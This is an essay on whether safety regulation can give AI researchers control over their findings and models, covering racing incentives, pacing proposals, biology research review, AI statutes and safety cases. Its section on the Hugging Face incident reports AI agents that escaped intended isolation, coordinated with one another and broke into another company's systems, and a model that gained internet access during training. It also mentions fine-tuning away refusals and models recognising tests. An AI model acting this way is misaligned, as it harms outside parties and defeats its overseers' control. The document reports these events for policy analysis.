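# Whether safety regulation can give AI researchers control over their findings and the systems they build

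## What control over a finding or a model consists of, and who holds it

Control over AI research is the power to decide what happens to a finding or a trained model, and to have that decision take effect. The people who do the research often lack it. A few companies do much of the work on the most capable models, and they usually own what their employees make and keep much of it secret. University researchers publish more freely, but few can afford to build such models. Outside experts who test a company's models do so on terms the company has agreed to. Governments have begun to write safety rules for AI, which can require tests before a release, limit what anyone may publish, or protect employees who report a danger. Each of these changes who decides. Whether researchers gain control depends on the decision at stake and on what they have made, because an idea, a file and an online service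 are not equally easy to control once other people want them.

### A method, a model and their copies

Suppose five researchers at an AI company discover a way to train models to a given level of ability with half the usual computing power. The company has them use it to build a large model. In testing, the model proves unusually good at finding security holes in software, a skill that helps both people who repair software and people who break into it.

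A finding is anything the researchers have learned that they could put into words, figures or code and hand to someone else, such as a method or a test result. A model, by contrast, is a network of many small calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that fix how strongly each unit acts on the next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs, and they are then stored in a file. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone who has it and enough computing power can run the model without asking permission.

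In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) describes a model as both information and a tool. People can copy and inspect the model file, but they can also use the model without receiving the file, which he compares to having a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. This second arrangement is hosted access, in which the weights stay on servers the developer controls and users send requests over the internet. The developer can see the requests, refuse some users and change the rules later. With an open-weight model, the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download. Some arrangements fall in between, such as letting customers adapt a model on the developer's servers or attaching a licence to the download.

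Before any release, the company would train the model to refuse harmful requests, add filters on its inputs and outputs, and set up monitoring for misuse. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it for harmless purposes such as adapting a model to legal drafting or a minority language, but fine-tuning on other examples can remove the refusals. When a developer hosts the model, it can vet what customers fine-tune for and run the filters on machines that customers cannot access. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filters.

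Even if a developer keeps its model's weights private, others can reproduce some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation requires an existing teacher, it does not by itself advance the frontier, but it does spread frontier abilities. A developer can make distillation harder by limiting how many requests each user may send, but it cannot rule it out while it still sells access to the model's outputs.

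Nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. An idea is even harder to recall because readers of a paper cannot unlearn its method, and the five researchers will take their knowledge of it to their next employers. Shevlane adds that whoever receives information can pass it on to people its original source would never have chosen.

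The five can sometimes publish the useful part and withhold the dangerous part. For example, they can publish a test result to warn the public that the model is good at breaking into systems, without explaining how to build another like it. Separating the two is much harder with working software. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive outputs. They released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could get the chatbot working if they found substitute code online. Access therefore depended on how persistent users were, which is a poor indicator of good intentions.

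A company that withholds a finding or a model can still publish it later, but it cannot make it secret again after publishing it.

### Five decisions

The power to determine what happens to the method and the model breaks down into five decisions:

- whether to begin the work, or stop it
- whether to publish the result
- on what terms others may use it
- whether to withdraw or repair it after release
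- whether to refuse to take part, or report a danger to someone who can act

A person can hold one of these kinds of control without the others. A developer that offers hosted access sets terms of use without publishing the method or the weights. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, an early language model. It treated some uses as generally safe, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. Control over withdrawal also depends on how the developer released the model. The developer of a hosted model can repair it for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only offer a better version and hope that people install it.

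A 2026 dispute at OpenAI shows that an employee can have influence without the power to decide. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher, helped write a proposal in August for AI companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's written reasoning from human readers. He shared it with colleagues, discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and says he had authorization to discuss it with an outside researcher. He could argue his case to senior people, but the choice of design remained the company's. OpenAI later fired him and two colleagues, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three deny having shared anything confidential with outsiders. On either account, OpenAI also decided which conversations it had authorized.

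### Four possible holders

Four parties can make these decisions: the individual researcher, the developer that employs them, the outside researcher, and the state. Outside researchers range from academics who train small models at universities and have no obligations to the big developers, to evaluators who examine a company's unreleased model and depend on that company for access.

The table shows the starting position in the running example, before any safety rule applies. It omits the state, which at that point makes these decisions only for work it funds or runs itself.

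| Decision | The five researchers | Their company | An outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin or stop the work | Can propose and object | Decides | Decides on their own projects only |
| Publish | Need permission | Decides | Decides on their own results; needs consent for a company's confidential material |
| Set terms of use | Can advise | Decides | Decides for models they build; accepts the company's terms for its model |
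| Withdraw or repair | Can propose a repair | Decides, for copies it still hosts | Can alert the company |
| Refuse or report | Can do so, at some risk to their jobs | Decides what it reports, and how it treats staff who refuse | Can do so, at some risk to future access |

The row on publishing shows the widest gap between people who do similar work. Major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to release their code and models with their papers, and *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) calls this the field's standard recommended practice. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that some employees at Google DeepMind in London say legally binding restrictions keep them from telling the public what they know about AI.

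Evaluators sit somewhere between the two, depending on their contract. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar the evaluating firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was working out three tiers of access in October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. Those in the upper two do not, though Anthropic can still require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public. The upper tiers give evaluators more control over their findings, but the developer grants that control and could presumably decline to renew it.

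"The researchers" in the table are five people, who may disagree. Suppose each could publish the method alone and had an independent one-in-ten chance of doing so. The chance that the method stayed private would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If publication needed the consent of all five, with the same odds for each, the chance that it came out would be one in 100,000. A legislator who wants to give researchers this decision therefore has to decide whether to give it to each researcher or only to the group. Because publication is permanent, giving it to each of them favours whoever is keenest to publish.

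### When control is meaningful

Control over a finding or a model is meaningful when the holder can decide what is done with it, the decision takes effect, and that decision still binds others once they have a copy.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 meets all three conditions. The company chose not to release the model to the public because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorization, according to a statement by its head of safety systems quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. OpenAI could enforce that decision because it had kept the model to itself.

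An outside evaluator can have much less control, even with good access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up that company's research. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company removed the material because it was commercially sensitive and risked giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR decided what to conclude and that decision took effect, but its control over the supporting evidence failed at the second condition.

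It is hard for outsiders to tell the two reasons apart. A trade secret about faster training is valuable for the same reason it is risky to spread, so a developer can sincerely cite safety while also protecting its business. Redaction is not always this heavy. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers including Anthropic, METR stated that redaction had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

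The third condition fails once other people have copies. If the company in the running example publishes its model's weights and the five persuade it to withdraw the model a month later, the company can take down the download page, but everyone who already has the file can keep using it.

Shevlane gives a good reason to doubt that open release shares control over a model more widely, using the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom and a power. Each person who downloads the model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how others use it. On this view, open release spreads the use of the technology, which may be well worth doing, but gives up the power to set common limits on it.

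Reporting differs from the other four decisions because the researcher benefits when information cannot be recalled. If a researcher warns a regulator that the model can break into computer systems, the company may punish her, but it cannot make the regulator forget the warning. She needs the law to protect her from punishment, which is less to ask of it than recalling a file.

### Four answers

People give four answers when asked whether safety regulation can secure meaningful control for researchers.

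One view is that regulation protects researchers' choices by giving legal force to demands like those in a public letter that more than 200 researchers had signed by October 2026. Reuters describes the letter as calling for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Another view is that regulation moves those choices to companies and governments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for instance, sets out a scheme that would require high-risk researchers to submit their results to a verification authority before publication. Some hold that no rule can control a model after its release, since a law can punish whoever published it but cannot retrieve the copies. Others hold that researchers should not have such control at all, because a few unelected specialists would then decide for everyone the technology affects.

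These answers conflict less than they seem to, since they mostly concern different decisions. The same law could give the five researchers a secure right to report what their model can do and let a government office decide whether to publish their method. Both the researchers and the office would still have little control over what someone did with the weights if that person had downloaded them the week before.

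## Rules that bind every competitor, and the freedom to hold back

Suppose the five researchers ask their company to hold the new model back for six months, so that software makers can repair the security holes it finds before attackers use them. Their managers agree that waiting would be safer, but they refuse because a rival is about to release a similar model and the company could lose many of its customers in that time. The managers are already legally free to wait, but they might agree to do so if a law made the rival wait too. This is the strongest reason to think that regulation can add to researchers' control.

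### Two developers and a penalty

In this hypothetical example, two developers each choose either to be careful, delaying a model until they have dealt with its known dangers, or to be fast. The table gives one developer's payoff, a single number for how it rates the outcome on money, reputation and safety combined.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | 3 | 1 |
| **Be fast** | 4 | 2 |

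Going fast is better against a careful rival (4 rather than 3) and against a fast one (2 rather than 1). So both developers go fast and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a regulator imposes a penalty F on any developer it catches going fast, and it detects a breach with probability q. Going fast then yields an average of 4 − qF against a careful rival, compared with 3 for being careful, and 2 − qF against a fast rival, compared with 1. Being careful is better in both cases when qF is greater than 1. A penalty of 5 is enough if the regulator detects more than one breach in five, but if it detects only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10. Once the condition holds, both developers are careful and get 3 each.

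The case for a penalty depends on these payoffs, which nobody can measure. If going fast against a careful rival had a payoff of only 2.5, a developer would choose to be careful whenever it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would be too. Reliable information about the rival would then matter more than a fine. If the risk of disaster lowered the payoff to 0 for each of two fast developers, being careful would be the better response to a fast rival even without a rule.

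The player in this game is also a company, so the five researchers gain only indirectly, because their managers lose their best reason for refusing a delay. The law protects a delay only up to the length it imposes on everyone, so legislators decide how long a developer can hold back without losing ground to a rival. If the law requires 60 days, the rival waits 60 days as well, but the other four months that the five want cost the company as much as before.

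The result changes if there is a third developer that the regulator cannot reach, perhaps because it is in another country. Suppose it always goes fast, and a developer facing at least one fast rival gets 1 if it is careful and 2 if it is fast. The penalty still makes the first two careful, because 1 is more than 2 − qF. But they now get 1 each, instead of the 2 each they would have got with no rule. They therefore have good reason to lobby against a rule they would otherwise have welcomed, and the third developer still releases its model.

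A weaker outsider does less damage. If it takes an amount L from each careful developer, the two that obey get 3 − L, which is still more than 2 as long as L is below 1. A rule can therefore leave some developers out and still be worth having for those it binds. Its value to them depends on how quickly the outsiders catch up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the leading American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On that estimate, a two-month wait would hurt them much less than a one-year wait.

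### What developers say about pausing alone

Anthropic has changed its rules in line with this reasoning. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it must add as its models become more capable and dangerous. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

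Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June the company became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, says the company's pledge from that month applied only if every rival slowed down too, so the company would never have to keep it. The complaint is fair if the payoffs are those in the table, where a developer does best by breaking its promise once the others have slowed. The pledge is more believable if the company prefers to be careful when its rivals are careful too.

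Employees of several companies made the same argument in "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter of July 28, 2026. They wrote that companies and countries are "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing this automation, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the newsletter writer thezvi says he thinks this is one reason so many people could sign, since they had to agree only that the option to slow down should exist.

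A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories from the first day, 267 of whom withheld their names. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The blogger thezvi reproduces an early count of 546 signatories at Anthropic (about 9.8 per cent of staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3.3 per cent) and 199 at Google (about 1.9 per cent). The percentages use employee numbers from LinkedIn.

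The letter is good evidence that the competition argument is common among people who build frontier models, though the other 96 per cent or so of staff may think differently. It is weaker evidence of what employees want when their employers disagree, because Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording. The signatories also asked for tools that governments would help develop, and claimed no new power for themselves. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that the wording was too soft. In comments quoted by thezvi, he complained that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, when many signatories had the end of human control in mind.

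### The 2026 debate on pacing

That September, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan based on this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each frontier developer would first give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that others could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first step on its own. Amodei argued that coordination would buy time for safety work without developers losing their commercial advantage. In the example, this is the move from 2 each to 3 each.

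OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A developer could then still use an unreleased model to build the next one, the process Amodei most wanted to slow. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown.

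Competition law may prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down, even if they want to. Rivals who jointly decide to offer less can be running a cartel, and *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that American specialists feared a collective slowdown would count as one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Earlier that month, in a statement posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI had called on developers to work together to slow development. A statute would remove much of the legal risk, since the companies would be obeying a law rather than a private agreement. It would also add a penalty for noncompliance, which a private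 agreement lacks.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and controls on the pace of the frontier as a whole. But he rejected a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable. Members of Congress Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

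Amodei's proposed speed limit is some of the clearest evidence for the competition argument. Anthropic had already begun to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wanted Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The difference is roughly how much longer the company will wait if its rivals must wait too. The figures do not prove the argument, because Amodei called the 14-day rule an experiment, and a longer wait might also suit a company that was already ahead.

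Anthropic has also held back without any such law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027. The delay was six weeks or more, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Tech Trenches quotes his estimate that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping an earlier model, Mythos, from general release between February and June. A developer can evidently pause alone, at least when it is ahead of its competitors. How much Anthropic gave up in November is hard to judge, because smaller-scale research continued during the delay and, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. Meanwhile, Google released four models between mid-October and November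 18, according to Freedom Bunker.

Amodei also thinks companies can make caution advantageous without a law. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the example, this would add a bonus b to the payoff for being careful, so the condition becomes b + qF > 1 and a smaller penalty is enough. It also gives researchers some influence, because employers compete to hire them. But Amodei concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers this a bad tradeoff because Anthropic's example encourages its rivals to race as well as to be careful.

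### When a weak rule lowers safety

The two developers in the example are rivals, but many AI products come from two companies working in sequence, with one training a general model and the other adapting it for hospitals or law firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this relationship mathematically and finds that a minimum safety standard can make the product less safe.

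A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for each company. The general developer then invests in performance and safety, and it can predict how the specialist will respond. The specialist can raise either level from where the general developer left it, and the two companies split the revenue.

In Laufer and colleagues' basic example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the two companies share equally, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, the general developer adds 0.25 units of safety, because beyond that point its costs rise faster than its half of the revenue. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason, bringing the product's safety to 0.5. Each company earns 0.25 and spends 0.0625, a net gain of 0.1875.

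Now suppose the law requires any product the specialist sells to have a safety level of at least 0.4, which is below the product's current level of 0.5. The general developer can now add no safety at all, because the specialist must make up the whole 0.4 to sell anything. The general developer then collects half the revenue, 0.2, at no cost. This is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops investing in safety and the product's safety level falls to 0.4. The table applies the same arithmetic to stronger rules.

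| Minimum for the general developer | Minimum for the specialist | Final safety | General developer's net gain from safety | Specialist's net gain from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone lowers safety. A minimum above 0.5, the level the companies would have reached without a rule, raises safety, but the specialist bears the whole cost. The best results come from setting demanding minimums for both companies, which doubles safety and leaves both earning more than they would without a rule. They could not have achieved this by promising each other to invest more, because the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it had promised. Laufer and colleagues call regulation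 a commitment device because it lets each company invest knowing that the other must invest too.

A weak law aimed only at the general developer's customers would give the developer's managers a financial reason to cut their safety researchers' work, whereas a minimum for the developer itself would give those researchers a legal argument for continuing. It is uncertain how far this applies to real companies, because the model reduces safety to a single number that the regulator can measure and assumes that the specialist cannot make the system it receives less safe. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning for performance can reduce safety, especially when the weights are open.

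### Who may build at the frontier

A rule strong enough to hold back the leading developers might also protect them from new competitors. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, made this objection to a proposal for licensing frontier models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be misused. If regulators insist on safe models, the public will therefore get only a restricted service, while a few companies keep the full model. Those companies can use it to build better models and extend their lead. Anyone who wants to catch up must ask a licensing board for permission, and the companies that the board regulates will try to influence it.

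Howard would regulate risky uses of models but not their development. The arithmetic above suggests that a weak standard for users may let developers do less, but it does not rule out a strong standard. Power can also become concentrated without licensing. In Alberto's judgement, two American companies dominated progress at the frontier by September 2026, when Congress had not enacted the speed limits Amodei later proposed. A licence could still make their position harder to challenge.

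Amodei's proposals revived the objection. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that regulation designed for companies with large legal teams would let those companies draft the rules and keep newcomers out. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that Amodei said much about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous and that regulation could change it, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

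The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is how companies capture their regulators. He argues that they usually do so slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate on AI is public and voters are wary of the industry. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports his reply and also describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which came to light only in October 2026. One of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise it. The episode gives some support to both sides, since the company worked in private but publicity forced a change.

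Supporters of regulation also reply that narrow thresholds would spare small groups. Amodei would apply the new rules only to companies at or near the frontier. A university team training small models would then need no licence and could make all the decisions it makes now. This addresses concerns about burdens on small groups better than concerns about concentration, because a team that grew large enough to challenge the leading companies would need permission.

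Any exempt developer is in the same position as the third one in the example, which the rule does not bind. Exemptions do little harm while exempt models are far behind, but a high threshold could leave out a developer close enough to make the others regret waiting. Amodei does not specify how much computing power or what level of capability would trigger the rules, and would leave that to a regulator. Until the regulator decides, start-ups and developers of open-weight models cannot tell whether the rules would cover them.

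## Rules on how experiments and training runs are carried out

A speed limit like the one Amodei proposed would determine how long the company in the running example has to wait, but not whether a particular experiment or training run is too dangerous to carry out at all. A mandatory review before the work begins could decide that. The review can help a researcher who wants to stop when her manager wants to carry on, but it can also stop a researcher who wants to carry on. Its effect on her control therefore depends on who reviews the work and whether she can challenge the decision.

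### Permission to begin: the case of dangerous biology

The United States has developed this kind of review furthest for gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or another biological agent in ways that can make it more dangerous. Some do this to learn how an outbreak might develop or how to treat it. But the altered agent could escape from the laboratory, or someone could use the results to make a weapon.

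A 2024 US policy relied largely on lists of agents and experiments. Researchers' institutions and the agencies funding the work had to review anything on the lists, and pathogens that might cause a pandemic needed a further federal review. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions had drawn up plans to comply by May 6, 2025, when the policy was due to take effect. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy. The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on July 20, 2026, more than 14 months after the order, and kept the suspension in force until its agencies had published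 guidance and set up the new reviews.

Under the 2026 policy, a virologist at an American university who wants federal money to study how a virus adapts to a new host must first compare her plan with seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, changing the hosts it can infect and making it resistant to treatment. The government will not fund work that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of doing so, if the consequences could seriously harm society. It can fund work that only has the potential to produce such an outcome, but only after a review. Work has this potential if people with scientific expertise would expect the outcome with more than trivial likelihood, so a result that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

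The virologist has to attest to her judgement in writing. If she thinks the work may fall into either category, she and a committee at her university analyse its risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If the funding agency is considering the proposal, they also send the agency a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, which can include changes to the experiment and limits on sharing information. A single federal body of officials and experts reviews these documents, normally for up to 90 days, and makes a recommendation before the agency decides.

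After she wins the grant, the university committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan. If the work changes in a way that may put it in the banned category, she must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report such a change, she and the university can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

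The policy therefore obliges her to stop the work without giving her a right to begin it. It provides no appeal against a refusal, although she can redesign the experiment and supply more information if the review body asks for it. Her university may also be stricter than the policy requires, because the government may treat any violation by her as the university's own.

The process depends heavily on what researchers report about their own work. Agencies check the attestations in proposals they are considering, but the review body may audit at most a quarter of negative attestations each year. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports infectious-disease experts' concern that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping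 High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, states that the government does not intend to impede basic or applied research, but without an appeal, a scientist has no formal way to show that an agency has misjudged her project.

A similar system for AI would cover only part of the research, because the government enforces the biology policy through its grants. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation, and it only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow the same procedures. Equivalent conditions on AI grants would bind university teams that train small models, but not the privately funded companies that train the most capable ones. The biology policy also leaves out purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person "of concern". Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls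 for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor research that combines AI with biology.

### What AI law requires before a release

The European Union's AI Act largely leaves research unregulated until it leads to a product. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

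A university team that builds a model only to study it can rely on Article 2(6), even while using the model. The five researchers cannot, because their company intends to sell the model they are building. They can rely on Article 2(8) during training and laboratory tests, but that exemption may end before the public release, because the Act counts supplying a system for the company's own use as putting it into service. Both exemptions keep the regulator out of the decision to begin, which stays with whoever already had it, so neither gives the five any power over their employer.

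Some duties start earlier for the largest models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, but does not have to wait for permission.

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have their own laws on frontier models. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from its internal use of a model. It must consider the risk that a model could get around the company's oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, by default every three months. New York's law,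 which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same general approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Neither California nor New York requires developers to seek permission before training a model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company interprets the Californian and European rules. It applies the required risk assessments to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to models used internally that might circumvent oversight. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) goes further by requiring safeguards during development, as well as at release, for systems with Critical capabilities, the higher of two levels. OpenAI (2026) says some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, so the company could presumably relax them without breaking the law.

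Congress may extend the law further into development. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. A developer can use such systems without releasing anything.

### The Hugging Face incident

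In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Sözcü's *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi* reports that OpenAI used the model at the centre of the incident only for research, so a law that applied only after a model's release would not have covered it.

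OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR, which investigated their behaviour, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which OpenAI's technical report dates to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

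OpenAI had not released the model and could still shut down the agents, but it did not know it needed to until a week after the attack. California's reporting rule might not have helped. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although a separate provision covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A break-in that harmed only computer systems could fall outside both provisions.

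OpenAI responded by stopping research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones. The reasons were the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

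On September 20, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access during training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

No law required these pauses, but they are poor evidence that a developer will stop in time, because OpenAI paused both times after a model had got past its limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

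### A safety case as a condition for training

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) had already considered how such arguments could inform decisions about training as well as deployment.

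Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of safety argument. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even though it could do great harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

The five researchers would struggle to make the first argument, because their model is unusually good at finding security holes. They could try the second by showing that the model cannot leave its test environment and that monitoring would catch an attempt. After the Hugging Face incident, a reviewer should want more than an assurance that the agents are isolated. For the third argument, the researchers would need evidence of how the model behaves when it does not recognise that it is being tested. The Indian Express article *How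 OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set limits beyond which a run cannot proceed.

OpenAI would have several senior managers review the safety case, each with the power to veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and both would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

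Giving each reviewer a veto gives the most influence to the most cautious one, whereas letting each of the five researchers publish alone would give it to whoever is keenest to publish. Suppose a safety case has a serious flaw and each of three reviewers has an even chance of spotting it. If they judge independently, all three miss it one time in eight. If they all rely on the same summary from the team that wants the run to continue, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance that all three miss the flaw could be close to one in two.

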